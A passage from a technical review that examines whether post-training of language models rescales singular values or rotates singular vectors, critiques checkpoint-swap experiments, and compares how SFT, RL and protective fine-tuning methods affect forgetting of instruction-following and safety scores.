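| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.902–0.910 | 0.974–0.985 | 1.380 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.995–0.998 | 0.990–1.004 | 1.411 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.999 | 0.986–0.994 | 1.395 |

The standard deviation of the ratios within each type of matrix is below 0.02 in every case. He and Cao conclude that post-training multiplies all the main singular values by nearly the same factor. For the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, the uniformity is weak evidence for this, since any small update leaves the ratios close to 1. The factors near 0.90 and 1.4 require larger updates. The summed squared changes in the singular values cannot exceed the squared size of the update, so the attention output matrices of the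 reasoning models must have changed by at least about a third of their original size.

Weight decay could explain some of the shrinkage. At every step, it multiplies all weights by a number slightly below 1, which scales every singular value by the same factor and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, scaling the singular values by 0.999 takes about 1,000 steps and scaling them by 0.996 takes about 4,000, both plausible for post-training. Scaling them by 0.90 would take about 100,000 steps, so the two mathematics models probably need another explanation.

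Weight decay cannot explain the growth in the attention output matrices. He and Cao suggest that this growth lengthens the model's reasoning by making it more confident in a few tokens and so less likely to choose the one that ends the answer. But all four reasoning models came from DeepSeek, and the growth factor is remarkably even across layers that receive different gradients. The growth may therefore come from something in DeepSeek's training set-up that long reasoning does not require.

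Uniform scaling rescales all of a matrix's existing directions by a single factor, so it cannot strengthen one direction relative to another. This is very different from the idea that post-training selects useful abilities by raising particular singular values. In attention, uniform scaling acts much like a change in temperature. The query and key factors for the instruction-tuned 1.5B model multiply to 0.82, which has roughly the same effect as raising the attention temperature by 21% and spreads attention more evenly. The match is not exact because Qwen2.5 also adds biases to its queries and keys.

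Yu and colleagues compared a wider range of pretrained models with their fine-tuned versions. In most, fine-tuning rescaled the singular values only mildly. The exceptions were mainly models pretrained on images and text and then adapted to ImageNet, an image classification task. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision also handles images and text, yet its singular values barely changed when it learned the card game from text. The size of the change therefore probably depends less on the kind of model than on how far and how aggressively the new training moves it from its pretrained state.

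### Changes in the singular vectors

He and Cao also compared the directions. They calculated UᵀU′ and VᵀV′, which express the new output and input directions in terms of the old ones, and found that the two matrices were nearly equal. They summarise post-training as

W′ ≈ (UQ)(αΣ)(VQ)ᵀ

where α is the common scaling factor and Q is a rotation shared by both sides. They infer that post-training reorients a structure built in pretraining, and that the rotation carries most of what the model learns.

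The shared rotation is weaker evidence than it looks because, by the formulas above, any small update turns the input and output vectors together wherever singular values are closely spaced. For contrast, He and Cao compared two base models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and found that their input and output vectors turned together much less closely. But these models differ far more than a base model differs from its post-trained version, with singular values 27% to 37% apart on average. A better control would add random noise of the same size as the post-training update to the base model.

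He and Cao's measure of disagreement between the two rotations also produces small numbers, because it divides by the number of singular values, n, rather than by its square root. Two unrelated sets of directions would score only about 0.036 in a matrix with 1,536 singular values. They do compare the score across models, which is more informative than its absolute size.

An orthogonal transformation can turn any complete set of orthonormal directions into any other, even if the two sets come from unrelated matrices. The fact that post-training rotates directions from pretraining is therefore not a finding in itself.

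He and Cao found that the vectors with the largest singular values turned least. This is expected from the gap formula, because the largest singular values usually lie furthest apart. But when Zhao and colleagues compared single output vectors of Llama-3-8B before and after full fine-tuning, they found that the angles varied widely, with no clear difference between leading and trailing directions. Their measure may explain part of the disagreement, because two neighbouring vectors that swap places when ranked by singular value appear to have turned by 90 degrees.

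Zhao and colleagues also argue that full fine-tuning preserves the space spanned by the pretrained output directions. They measured the share of the fine-tuned matrix's squared size that lies in this space and found that it stayed close to 1. But the fine-tuned weights are mostly the original weights, so the share would stay high whatever the direction of a small update. If the pretrained matrix is square and has full rank, the share is always 1.

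Jin and colleagues prefer subspace angles because they are not affected by such swaps, but their results conflict. For the key matrix in the first layer, they report angles that start at 25 to 30 degrees and rise to 90 degrees after supervised training. Another set of measurements in the same paper gives much smaller angles for the leading input directions:

| Leading directions compared | After supervised training | From supervised training to RL |
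|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00° | 0.27° |
| 8 | 0.00° | 0.68° |
| 64 | 0.71° | 0.94° |
| 384 | 0.88° | 1.00° |
| 512 | 13.93° | 1.03° |

The larger angles are hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence. A key matrix in these models has fewer outputs than inputs, so its full set of output directions spans the whole output space, and any angle measured there must be zero. The input directions span only part of the input space, but if all their angles were at least 25 degrees, the update would be at least 42% as large as the new matrix, which is very unlikely at such a low learning rate. The angles in the table are more credible. The jump at 512 directions is also less surprising than it looks, because a small gap between singular values at that point would be enough to cause it.

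### Supervised training compared with reinforcement learning

Zhu and colleagues report that RL left the singular values nearly unchanged and turned the leading subspaces only slightly, while supervised training changed both much more. They compared checkpoints by the principal angles between their leading subspaces and by normalised spectral drift, which is the size of the change in the list of singular values divided by the size of the original list. The difference held for Qwen3-8B and for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with more than 3,000 steps of RL. RL-trained agents that search the web or use tools also showed little change.

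The best-controlled comparison applied supervised training and RL separately to Qwen3-14B-Base, with similar final performance in mathematics. Supervised training left 18.8% of the stored weights unchanged, and RL left 68.3%. Because the weights were stored in bfloat16, which has limited precision, "unchanged" means that a weight moved by less than roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of its value. RL made the smaller update, which should change both singular values and singular vectors less. The comparison does not show whether either method changes singular values more than singular vectors.

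The results of Zhu and colleagues are compatible with those of He and Cao, who seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that supervised training and RL have essentially the same effect on the weights. He and Cao examined three RL-trained models of seven billion parameters each and found even more uniform scaling and more closely matched rotations than in the supervised models. But these measures describe the form of the change more than its size, and smaller updates make both patterns cleaner.

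The two papers on the card game both report that the angle curves for supervised training and RL almost coincide. RL started from the supervised model, and both curves measure the distance from the original model, so the RL curve includes the turns made by supervised training. The overlap therefore shows only that RL added little. In the table above, however, RL turned the leading directions slightly more than supervised training did. Whether supervised training turns them further than RL probably depends on the learning rate, the data and the length of each stage.

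Zhu and colleagues explain the small RL updates by a limit on how far each step moves the model's output probabilities. RL trains on the model's own answers, which keeps each new version close to the previous one. Under their assumptions, this limit also bounds ΔW, and so bounds the changes in singular values and subspaces. The bound applies to a single step, so it does not by itself keep the total change small over thousands of steps.

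Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* that an RL-trained model's internal features drift little from the base model's, and that a linear approximation around the base model often reproduces the trained model's outputs well. Individual singular vectors could still rotate a lot in such a model, because how far they rotate depends on the gaps between singular values.

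Zhu and colleagues also claim that RL avoids the leading directions. They rebuilt each matrix from its leading singular components and called the largest entries of the result "principal weights". RL changed these entries less often than expected by chance. Rounding may explain part of this, because principal weights tend to be large and a large weight must move further before its stored value changes.

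A training experiment by Zhu and colleagues gives better evidence, at least for RL, against the version of the rescaling hypothesis in which adaptation mainly reweights the dominant components. When they let RL change only the principal half of the weights, the model learned much less well. When they froze the large principal weights and trained the remaining 70% or so, the run closely followed unrestricted RL.

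### Whether rotation costs less than rescaling

In the appendix to *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin and colleagues propose a reason why training would rotate singular vectors but leave singular values unchanged. They consider two consecutive matrices with the product W₂W₁ and rotate the space between them. With the paper's order of multiplication corrected, W₁ becomes RW₁ and W₂ becomes W₂Rᵀ, where R is a rotation by a small angle proportional to the step size η. This changes neither the product nor the singular values of either matrix.

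They calculate that the squared size of this change is of order η², while a direct change to the singular values has a squared size of order η. Since η is far below 1, the rotation would be a much smaller change, and an optimiser that penalises large changes would tend to produce it instead.

The comparison fails because it squares the size of only one of the two changes. The singular values are assumed to change by an amount of order η, so the square of that change is also of order η². In the 2 × 2 example, rotating the output by 0.01 radians changes the matrix by 0.112, and so does raising both singular values by 1%.

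Weight decay penalises the squared size of the weights, which doesn't change when the singular vectors rotate. Raising a singular value σ by a small amount Δσ increases the penalty in proportion to 2σΔσ. Lowering it by the same amount reduces the penalty by about as much, so weight decay pushes singular values down rather than keeping them constant.

Plain gradient descent also would not make this rotation, because the product of the two matrices stays the same and the slope of the loss along the rotation is therefore zero. A rotation with no effect on the output cannot explain how training changed the model's behaviour. Transformers allow fewer rotations that leave the output unchanged than the argument assumes. The feed-forward layers have a nonlinear step between their matrices, and each attention head weights positions differently, so a rotation that mixes heads would change the output.

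A simpler explanation is that an update with no preferred direction would be almost entirely off-diagonal in the basis of the original singular vectors. Because the singular values are closely spaced, even small off-diagonal coefficients would rotate individual singular vectors by large angles.

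## Swapping singular values and vectors between checkpoints

Swapping singular values and vectors between checkpoints tests which of them carries a learned behaviour. The experimenter takes two checkpoints of one model, from before and after some training, rebuilds each weight matrix with the singular values of one and the singular vectors of the other, and runs the hybrid on a benchmark. This is a more direct test than measuring how far the values and vectors moved, because a small change can affect behaviour more than a large one.

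### The four combinations

The earlier matrix is U₀Σ₀V₀ᵀ and the later one is U₁Σ₁V₁ᵀ. The last two columns give the output of the 2 × 2 example for the input (1, 1). Training moved this output from (14, 1) to (14, 3).

| Values | Vectors | Behaviour if training only rescaled | Every weight trained | Only singular values trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | Earlier | (14, 1) | (14, 1) |
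| Later | Earlier | Later | (14.19, 1.03) | (14, 3) |
| Earlier | Later | Earlier | (13.82, 2.96) | (14, 1) |
| Later | Later | Later | (14, 3) | (14, 3) |

If the rescaling hypothesis is right, the behaviour should follow the values. In the unrestricted run it follows the vectors.

Restoring the earlier singular values changes the later matrix by exactly the distance between the two lists of values. In the unrestricted run, that distance is 0.19, while training moved the matrix by 1.41. When the two lists are nearly equal, the hybrid with earlier values is nearly the later checkpoint, and the hybrid with earlier vectors is nearly the earlier checkpoint. This is common because, as *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) points out, large singular values barely move when an update is small compared with the matrix. Small singular values can move more relative to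 their size.

The last column of the table assumes that each singular value stays with its own singular vectors. In practice, researchers sort each checkpoint's singular values from largest to smallest and match them by position, which can hide a rescaling. Suppose training exchanges the singular values 10 and 5 without rotating any vectors. The sorted list is 10, 5 before and after training, so restoring the original values does nothing, and restoring the original vectors undoes the training. Researchers would then attribute the change to the vectors, even though training changed only the values.

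Something similar can happen on a small scale throughout a large matrix's list of singular values. If 4,096 singular values are 0.001 apart and training moves each one at random by about 0.01, the sorted list moves only about a quarter as far. The deletion test by Qi, Tang and Zhu avoids this problem because it removes the diagonal part of an update in the original directions, regardless of the order of the singular values.

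### Base-model values in post-trained models

He and Cao kept the singular vectors of post-trained models and replaced their singular values with those of the base model, multiplied by one constant for each type of matrix. The constants are the average scaling factors rounded to one decimal place, which are 0.9 for the two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math models and 1.0 for the other two instruction-tuned models. For the reasoning models, they are 1.4 in the attention output matrices and 1.0 everywhere else. Each model could write at most 1,024 tokens per answer, and the scores are averages over three runs.

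| Base model | Post-training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average tokens on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Instruction | 85.14 → 85.59 | 65.47 → 61.67 | 305 → 303 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruction | 95.75 → 95.25 | 70.06 → 73.00 | 299 → 304 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction | 34.70 → 34.92 | 31.46 → 32.60 | 166 → 146 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction | 94.24 → 94.11 | 70.53 → 69.13 | 282 → 299 |
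| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Reasoning | 62.88 → 69.45 | 32.73 → 41.46 | 540 → 427 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reasoning | 62.70 → 72.28 | 47.60 → 53.66 | 729 → 451 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasoning | 60.17 → 68.72 | 32.73 → 29.73 | 627 → 651 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Reasoning | 70.61 → 79.49 | 53.13 → 52.33 | 583 → 411 |

The instruction-tuned models' scores hardly change on GSM8K. On MATH-500 they change by one to four points, with two rising and two falling. For Llama and the 14B Qwen model the constant is 1.0, so these hybrids have exactly the base model's singular values, yet they score about the same as the post-trained models. This is evidence against the rescaling hypothesis as a description of instruction tuning.

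This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the swap changed the main singular values of the instruction-tuned models by about 1% or less on average. The tables also give no scores for the base models, some of which may already have been good at these problems. If so, a stable score does not show that the hybrid kept what post-training added. Llama's score of 34.70 is also a reason for caution, since the older Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 75.89 on GSM8K in the Transformer² experiments. Many of the newer model's answers may have been marked wrong because of their format.

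As a control, He and Cao gave the 1.5B models the singular values of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has the same architecture but different pretraining. Accuracy fell to zero on every test. They conclude that the shape of the base model's list of singular values is essential. But the substituted values were also much smaller, averaging 63% to 73% of the correct base model's values, depending on the type of matrix. In the instruction-tuned model, this more than halves the attention scores and shrinks the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers. The loss of scale alone might break the model. A better control would rescale the substituted values so that each matrix keeps its overall size.

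### Uniform scaling as a temperature

He and Cao interpret the constant as a temperature, a number that divides the attention scores before the softmax function turns them into weights. Scaling both the query and key matrices by α multiplies every score by α², so the temperature is 1/α², or 1.23 for α = 0.9. If there are only two tokens and their original scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring token then gets 83% of the attention instead of 88%.

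This part of the argument is sound, apart from the biases in Qwen2.5. He and Cao then extend it to the other matrices, arguing that the scaling adds up over the layers and changes how confident the model is in its next token. Their equations leave out the normalisation layers.

A transformer adds the output of each attention and feed-forward block to a running vector. Before this vector enters the next block, a normalisation layer divides it by its typical size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. If the token's initial vector and every later contribution shrank by the same factor, normalisation would cancel that factor.

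The cancellation is incomplete because the initial vector does not shrink and the contributions shrink by different amounts. With α = 0.9, attention contributions fall to 0.81 of their original size, since they pass through the value and output matrices. Feed-forward contributions pass through three scaled matrices and fall to roughly 0.73. Once these contributions outweigh the initial vector, the main effect left after normalisation is that attention contributions are about 11% larger relative to feed-forward ones than before. Another normalisation layer comes just before the model computes its output scores, so the length of the running vector does not determine the model's final confidence either.

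The attention temperature depends on the learned weights in the normalisation layers as well as on the query and key matrices. He and Cao found that post-training left the direction of these weights almost unchanged but scaled their length by a factor that varies somewhat between layers. If the normalisation weights before an attention block are scaled by β, and the query and key matrices are each scaled by α, the attention scores are multiplied by α²β². With β = 1.11, α = 0.9 would have almost no effect on attention. Some newer models, including Qwen3, also normalise the queries and keys, which removes the effect of a uniform factor in those two matrices.

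He and Cao also inserted the base values without any constant and measured attention entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its attention more evenly. Entropy barely changed in the Qwen models on a few example questions. They interpret this as evidence that the scaling adjusts a temperature without altering the model's structure. But changing a temperature directly changes entropy, which rises by 23% in the two-token example above. If removing the constant barely changes entropy, the constant probably does little as a temperature.

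The factor of about 1.4 in the reasoning models scales the output matrix, which acts after the softmax, so it gives attention a larger share of the running vector and doesn't change the attention temperature. He and Cao suggest that it makes the model less likely to end its answer. The swap roughly tests this, because rounding to 1.4 slightly raised the factor in the three Qwen reasoning models and slightly lowered it in Llama. On both mathematics tests, the Qwen answers became shorter and the Llama answers longer, the opposite of what the suggestion implies. However, rounding also changed the other matrices by up to 5%, which may have affected answer length.

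### What the token limit does to reasoning scores

A 1,024-token limit penalizes models trained to write long solutions, because an answer cut off before it gives a result counts as wrong. Before the swap, the 1.5B reasoning model averaged 952 tokens on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each. It scored 7.0%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so most of its answers probably never reached a choice. He and Cao knew about the problem and, for the harder tests, told the models to keep their reasoning short.

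On GSM8K, the swap shortened the Qwen reasoning models' answers by 21% to 38% and raised their scores by 6.6 to 9.6 points. He and Cao suggest that the swap removes noise from the singular values, making the models more efficient. A simpler possibility is that more answers now finish before they are cut off. Another of their edits, which replaces some directions in the feed-forward matrices with an approximation, raised the 7B reasoning model's GSM8K score from 62.70 to 82.46 and shortened its answers from 729 to 424 tokens. Such a crude edit is unlikely to have made the model that much better at arithmetic.

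Llama fits this explanation less well, since its GSM8K score rose by 8.6 points while its answers became slightly longer. The limit may still have contributed, because an average length doesn't show how many answers hit it. Repeating the swap with a limit high enough for complete answers would show whether any of these gains are real.

### Undoing the rotation on one side

In a different ablation, He and Cao kept U₁ and Σ₁ but replaced the input directions V₁ with V₀, either in all the attention matrices or in all the feed-forward ones. They also tried replacing only the output directions. Every model scored zero on every test. They conclude that the matching rotation of input and output directions encodes the core of what a model learns in post-training.

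But this edit would break almost any model, whatever it had learned. The new matrix is

U₁Σ₁V₀ᵀ = W₁(V₁V₀ᵀ)

so the edit turns every input by the rotation V₁V₀ᵀ before the trained matrix acts on it. That rotation can be large even when training changed very little. In the previous section's matrix with diagonal entries 5.05 and 4.95, an update of 0.1 moved the outputs by about 2% but turned both sets of singular vectors by 32 degrees. Undoing the turn on the input side alone changes the outputs by about 55%. Random noise of the same size as a post-training update could cause the same kind of damage.

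Swapping singular vectors between checkpoints can also introduce sign errors. Yu and colleagues note that flipping the signs of uᵢ and vᵢ together leaves a matrix unchanged, so software may choose opposite signs for two nearly identical matrices. Pairing uᵢ from one decomposition with vᵢ from the other then reverses that channel's sign.

He and Cao repaired the model by replacing V₀ with V₀U₀ᵀU₁, which applies the output side's rotation to the input side. For attention in the instruction-tuned 1.5B model, this restored the GSM8K score to 84.53. If both sides rotated in the same way, the repair puts V₁ back with the right signs. Its success confirms that the two rotations roughly match, but small updates tend to produce matching rotations anyway. Testing the rescaling hypothesis requires restoring the earlier singular vectors on both sides together while keeping the later singular values.

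### Earlier values and vectors in the card game

Jin and colleagues ran that test on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-7B, using the card game GeneralPoints. In training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. A second evaluation counts them as 11, 12 and 13 to see whether the model can apply its arithmetic under a new rule. During supervised training, Llama's accuracy under the new rule peaked at 17.5% at checkpoint 140 and then declined, while accuracy under the training rule kept rising. Later RL recovered some of the loss.

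The experiments swapped singular values and vectors between the peak and the end of supervised training (checkpoints 140 and 1,100 for Llama, 120 and 800 for Qwen), and again between the end of supervised training and the end of RL. The swaps covered the query, key, value and feed-forward matrices. To locate the effects, the experiments restored an increasing number of layers or leading singular components.

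Restoring the earlier values made almost no difference in either model, under either rule, for either stage of training. Restoring the earlier vectors had much larger effects:

| Stage undone | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | Lower accuracy under the training rule; some accuracy under the new rule returns | Lower accuracy under the training rule; little change under the new rule |
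| RL | Lower accuracy under both rules | Fairly stable under both rules, with some fluctuation |

We would expect this pattern if the change between checkpoints is in the singular vectors. The singular values moved by at most about 0.005, but even a shift that small could have mattered if it affected the right directions. The value swap makes that unlikely for this task, subject to the caveat about sorted lists.

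We learn less from swapping the vectors, because the two checkpoints have almost the same singular values. Restoring all the earlier vectors therefore nearly recreates the earlier checkpoint, at least in the matrices that Jin and colleagues swapped. This should lower accuracy under the training rule and recover some under the new one, because the earlier checkpoint performed that way.

The step-by-step results are more detailed but harder to trust, because mixing singular vectors from two checkpoints generally produces a set that is no longer orthonormal. Jin and colleagues, for example, report that restoring Llama's top 768 or last 1,024 singular vectors brought back accuracy under the new rule. In the matrix with entries 5.05 and 4.95, restoring only the leading pair strengthens one direction by about half and weakens another by about half, although the update changed outputs by only 2%.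 When several hundred vectors are restored as a block, most of this damage should affect directions near the boundary between restored and unrestored vectors.

The test also has only 234 hands, so a score near 17.5% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and small changes along these curves may be noise. Jin and colleagues say that the restorations are not a complete causal account. A follow-up, *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), nevertheless uses the idea in training by penalising both rotation and rescaling within the leading singular directions.

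### Pretrained directions in fine-tuned BERT

Yu and colleagues report the result most favourable to rescaling. They fine-tuned BERT, a small older language model, on four classification tasks from GLUE, then replaced fine-tuned singular vectors with pretrained ones while keeping the fine-tuned singular values. Performance hardly changed, but it fell substantially when they used random vectors or zeros instead. Swapping the 30 leading singular vectors between models fine-tuned for different tasks also did little harm to performance and sometimes improved it.

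Here the later checkpoint keeps its behaviour when given the earlier checkpoint's singular vectors, as the rescaling hypothesis predicts. But the main analysis covers only the leading 30 of each matrix's 768 vectors, and these barely moved in fine-tuning, so putting them back changes the matrix very little. The random-vector control shows that the model needs its leading directions, but not whether fine-tuning worked by changing their strengths.

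Yu and colleagues also found that singular values stayed nearly constant in most of the models they examined. If that holds for BERT too, neither the leading vectors nor the values moved much, and the new skill may lie in the remaining directions or in the newly trained output layer. Restoring only the values would have helped tell these possibilities apart.

### Why a failed value swap does not rule out training the values

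All of these swaps address the description question, because they use models in which every weight could change during training. They provide little evidence about whether training the singular values alone is sufficient. In the 2 × 2 example, the singular values accounted for almost none of the change when training was unrestricted, but training them alone was still enough.

When training can change only the singular values, they may also move much further than in unrestricted training. At the learning rate that Lingam and colleagues used for plain SVFT, one step can change a singular value by about 0.05, ten times the largest change that Jin and colleagues measured between their checkpoints.

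The card game would suit a direct comparison. One could start from Llama's checkpoint 140, train only the singular values on the remaining examples, and compare accuracy under both rules with that of the full run.

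## Instruction following, safety and forgetting

Results on word problems, code and card games do not show whether training only a model's singular values is enough to make it helpful or safe. A limited search found no study that compared this method with LoRA or full fine-tuning for turning a base model into an assistant, learning from human preferences, refusing dangerous requests or answering more honestly. It also found no test of whether harmless training that changes only the singular values makes a model less safe.

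The nearest evidence comes from methods that adjust something other than singular values, and from models in which every weight could change.

### Preference training and refusal

*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) describes FSRL, a method loosely similar to singular-value-only tuning. A sparse autoencoder splits the model's internal state at one layer into features, and a small adapter learns to strengthen or weaken them. Training used SimPO, which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. In one comparison, FSRL fitted the preferences better than full fine-tuning and scored higher on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, but it disrupted mathematical reasoning. Adjusting existing features can therefore be enough to fit a preference objective, but these features are directions in one layer's activations, so the result does not directly apply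 to the singular directions of weight matrices.

*SafeEvo* (2026) found that base models already contain working refusal circuits, groups of components that together produce refusals. The components in these circuits changed gradually during safety SFT of Llama-3-8B. This fits the intuition that pretraining supplies the ability to refuse, but it does not favour the rescaling hypothesis, because circuits can also change through new connections.

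Zhu and colleagues measured how preference training changed the weights of two models trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one with SimPO and one with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which also learns from pairs of answers. In both, the singular values stayed nearly the same and the leading subspaces turned only slightly, as in their RL models for reasoning. The changes also tended to avoid the principal weights. They plotted these results but did not list the values.

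They call these models examples of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but DPO and SimPO usually train on a fixed set of answer pairs. Their explanation for small RL updates assumes that the model keeps generating new answers during training, so it does not directly apply here. A low learning rate could produce the same pattern. The starting model had already been through post-training, so the measurement covers only a late part of the change from base model to assistant. Near-constant singular values also cannot show whether the new preferences depend on rescaling or rotation. Restoring the original singular values, as in the card game, would test this better.

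### What mathematics training does to alignment

Outside the card game, Jin and colleagues trained every weight of Qwen2.5-7B on worked mathematics solutions, then applied RL on mathematics problems with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They tracked scores on six non-mathematics tests, including MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, which are multiple-choice exams covering many subjects.

| Test | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
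|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instruction following) | 61.37 | 52.13 | 52.31 |
| Safety | 74.50 | 70.10 | 72.90 |
| TruthfulQA | 66.96 | 59.50 | 65.20 |
| GPQA | 33.93 | 32.80 | 33.92 |
| MMLU-Pro | 67.14 | 65.71 | 71.43 |
| SuperGPQA | 27.65 | 26.42 | 32.10 |
| Average | 55.26 | 51.11 | 54.64 |

Jin and colleagues label the first column the best checkpoint of SFT, but *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a follow-up from the same group, reports identical scores for the untuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model therefore never improved on these tests during SFT and lost alignment that its developers had already trained into it.

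On average, RL recovered 85% of the loss, but the recovery varied widely between benchmarks. More than half of the recovered points came from the two multiple-choice exams, where the model finished above its starting score. RL recovered 64% of the loss on safety and 76% on TruthfulQA. Instruction following hardly recovered. Of IFEval's 541 prompts, the model passed 50 fewer after SFT, then one more after RL. The MMLU-Pro scores are all multiples of 1/70, which suggests a sample of only 70 questions. If so, the model answered four more questions correctly after RL.

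The 3-billion-parameter model recovered only 36% of its average loss. Longer SFT steadily worsened its instruction following, from 54.16 before training to 39.37 at checkpoint 2,400. Safety fell early and then stayed at about 60. Applying RL at checkpoint 2,400 lowered safety further, from 61.80 to 58.00.

RL without the supervised stage had a much larger effect on the 7B model. After 400 steps of GRPO, its safety score had fallen from 74.50 to 6.50 and its GPQA score from 33.93 to 15.18, while its IFEval score had slipped only to 58.96. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model was not competent enough at the task for RL to work well. But it already scored 52% on AMC 2023 before RL, and that score rose slightly. Its final GPQA score was below the 25% expected from guessing, so many answers were probably in a form that the grader could not read. The same problem may explain part of the drop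 in the safety score.

The singular-vector measurements in this work come from the card game, so these scores alone do not show that the loss of safety or instruction following is linked to rotation of the singular vectors. The follow-up work tests for this link more directly by restricting how the weights can change.

### Two ways to protect the leading directions

Jin and colleagues proposed a protected update that removes part of the gradient G before each step:

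G′ = (I − UₖUₖᵀ) G (I − VₖVₖᵀ)

Here Uₖ and Vₖ hold the protected directions, which are the k leading output and input directions. The left factor removes everything that would write to those output directions, and the right factor removes everything that would read from those input directions. To reduce forgetting, *OPLoRA* (2025) places the same two factors around LoRA's update.

Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning (RPSFT) instead adds a penalty to the training loss:

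λ‖Uₖᵀ(W − W₀)Vₖ‖²

The penalty equals λ times the sum of mᵢⱼ² over all i and j up to k, where mᵢⱼ are the coefficients of the change in the pretrained directions. It therefore discourages rescaling the leading directions (i = j) as strongly as creating new connections among them, despite the method's name.

The table shows how the two methods treat each kind of change, compared with singular-value-only tuning.

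| Change | Protected update | RPSFT | Singular values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling a leading direction | Blocked | Penalised | Allowed |
| Connecting two leading directions | Blocked | Penalised | Blocked |
| Connecting a leading direction to a weaker one | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Connecting two weaker directions | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Rescaling a weaker direction | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

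In the 2 × 2 example, with k = 1, RPSFT would not penalise the unrestricted change, even though that change rotates the leading directions. The protected update would allow only the u₂v₂ᵀ term, so training would have to triple the second singular value, as singular-value-only tuning does.

The argument for protecting the leading directions is that the model is especially sensitive to changes in them. If the model already performs well on an old task, the gradient of that task's loss is close to zero, and a weight change Δw increases the loss by roughly ½ΔwᵀHΔw, where H describes the curvature of the loss. H is too large to compute for a language model, so the RPSFT paper uses squared gradients instead. In the query matrix of the first attention layer, the block formed by the 768 leading directions contains about 5% of the coefficients but about 20% of the total squared gradient. This block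 includes the leading singular values, so the result is also a reason to be careful when rescaling them.

### How much forgetting these methods prevent

In the card game, average accuracy under the training rule over twelve checkpoints was about the same with the protected update (52.2%) as without it (52.5%). Under the new rule, protection raised average accuracy from 10.1% to 11.7%, a gain of about four hands out of 234. It helped at nine checkpoints and hurt at two.

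Most of the forgetting still happened with protection. Between checkpoints 100 and 1,200, accuracy under the new rule fell by 11.5 points without protection and by 7.7 points with it. The measured rotation of the leading 256 input directions was zero with protection, but it was below one degree even without it. Rotation of the strongest directions therefore cannot explain most of the loss in this experiment.

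The RPSFT experiments are closer to alignment. They trained all the weights of three instruction-tuned models on about 25,000 mathematics solutions, with k = 768 and λ = 1. RPSFT took 6% more GPU time than ordinary SFT. Each cell gives the scores before training, after SFT and after RPSFT, each averaged over at least four answers per question.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
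| Mathematics, six tests | 17.64 / 25.70 / 26.01 | 36.53 / 37.81 / 39.20 | 26.65 / 25.65 / 26.86 |
| IFEval | 32.30 / 32.58 / 31.93 | 64.23 / 54.48 / 58.32 | 58.09 / 47.97 / 49.72 |
| Safety | 59.43 / 57.83 / 60.55 | 73.00 / 70.30 / 70.45 | 65.90 / 59.98 / 60.83 |
| TruthfulQA | 59.50 / 56.29 / 57.82 | 66.37 / 62.43 / 61.40 | 61.04 / 50.55 / 52.30 |
| Six outside tests | 41.57 / 43.31 / 43.40 | 54.08 / 52.66 / 53.41 | 47.32 / 41.12 / 42.76 |

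RPSFT prevented about half of the average loss on the larger Qwen model and a quarter on the smaller one. It did less for alignment. On the larger model, it prevented 39% of the loss in instruction following but only 6% of the loss in safety, and truthfulness fell further than with ordinary SFT. Llama's safety score was 2.7 points higher than with SFT. The paper doesn't cite a source for its safety benchmark, so it is hard to know what kind of behaviour the score measures.

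After a further round of RL, the safety scores of the SFT and RPSFT models differed by at most half a point in all three cases. RPSFT still averaged 1.1 to 1.4 points higher than SFT on the six outside tests.

Another baseline in the same experiments, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), weakens the training signal from tokens to which the model assigns low probability. It preserved alignment better than RPSFT on both Qwen models, although it does not protect any singular directions. On the smaller model, it scored 66.03 on safety, 52.59 on IFEval and 57.93 on TruthfulQA. The RPSFT paper attributes DFT's advantage to its learning less mathematics. That is plausible for the larger model, but on the smaller one DFT scored slightly higher in mathematics than ordinary SFT. DFT also often moved the smaller model's internal states further from their original values than the other methods did, so staying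 close to the pretrained model is evidently not the only way to preserve its behaviour.

With k set to its maximum, RPSFT penalises every weight change equally. On Qwen2.5-7B, this kept the outside average, measured with one answer per question, at 55.21, close to the original model's 55.26. But the mathematics score rose by only 0.6 points, compared with 2.7 at k = 768. The safety score was 70.10, no higher than after ordinary SFT, so limiting the size of the update did not protect safety in this run.

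LoRA did not reliably protect alignment either. On Qwen2.5-7B, rank-32 LoRA scored 45.84 on IFEval and 67.60 on safety, compared with 52.13 and 70.10 for full fine-tuning. LoRA also left the model worse at mathematics than before training. On Llama, LoRA scored higher on safety than full fine-tuning (63.80 compared with 57.90), but achieved less than a sixth of the gain in mathematics.

### Whether fixed directions prevent forgetting

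If rotating the singular vectors caused forgetting, tuning only the singular values should be especially safe. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA adds strong new singular vectors, which they call intruder dimensions, while full fine-tuning does not. By changing the singular values of these vectors after training, they showed that the vectors cause forgetting. Tuning only the singular values avoids this source of forgetting because it cannot create intruder dimensions.

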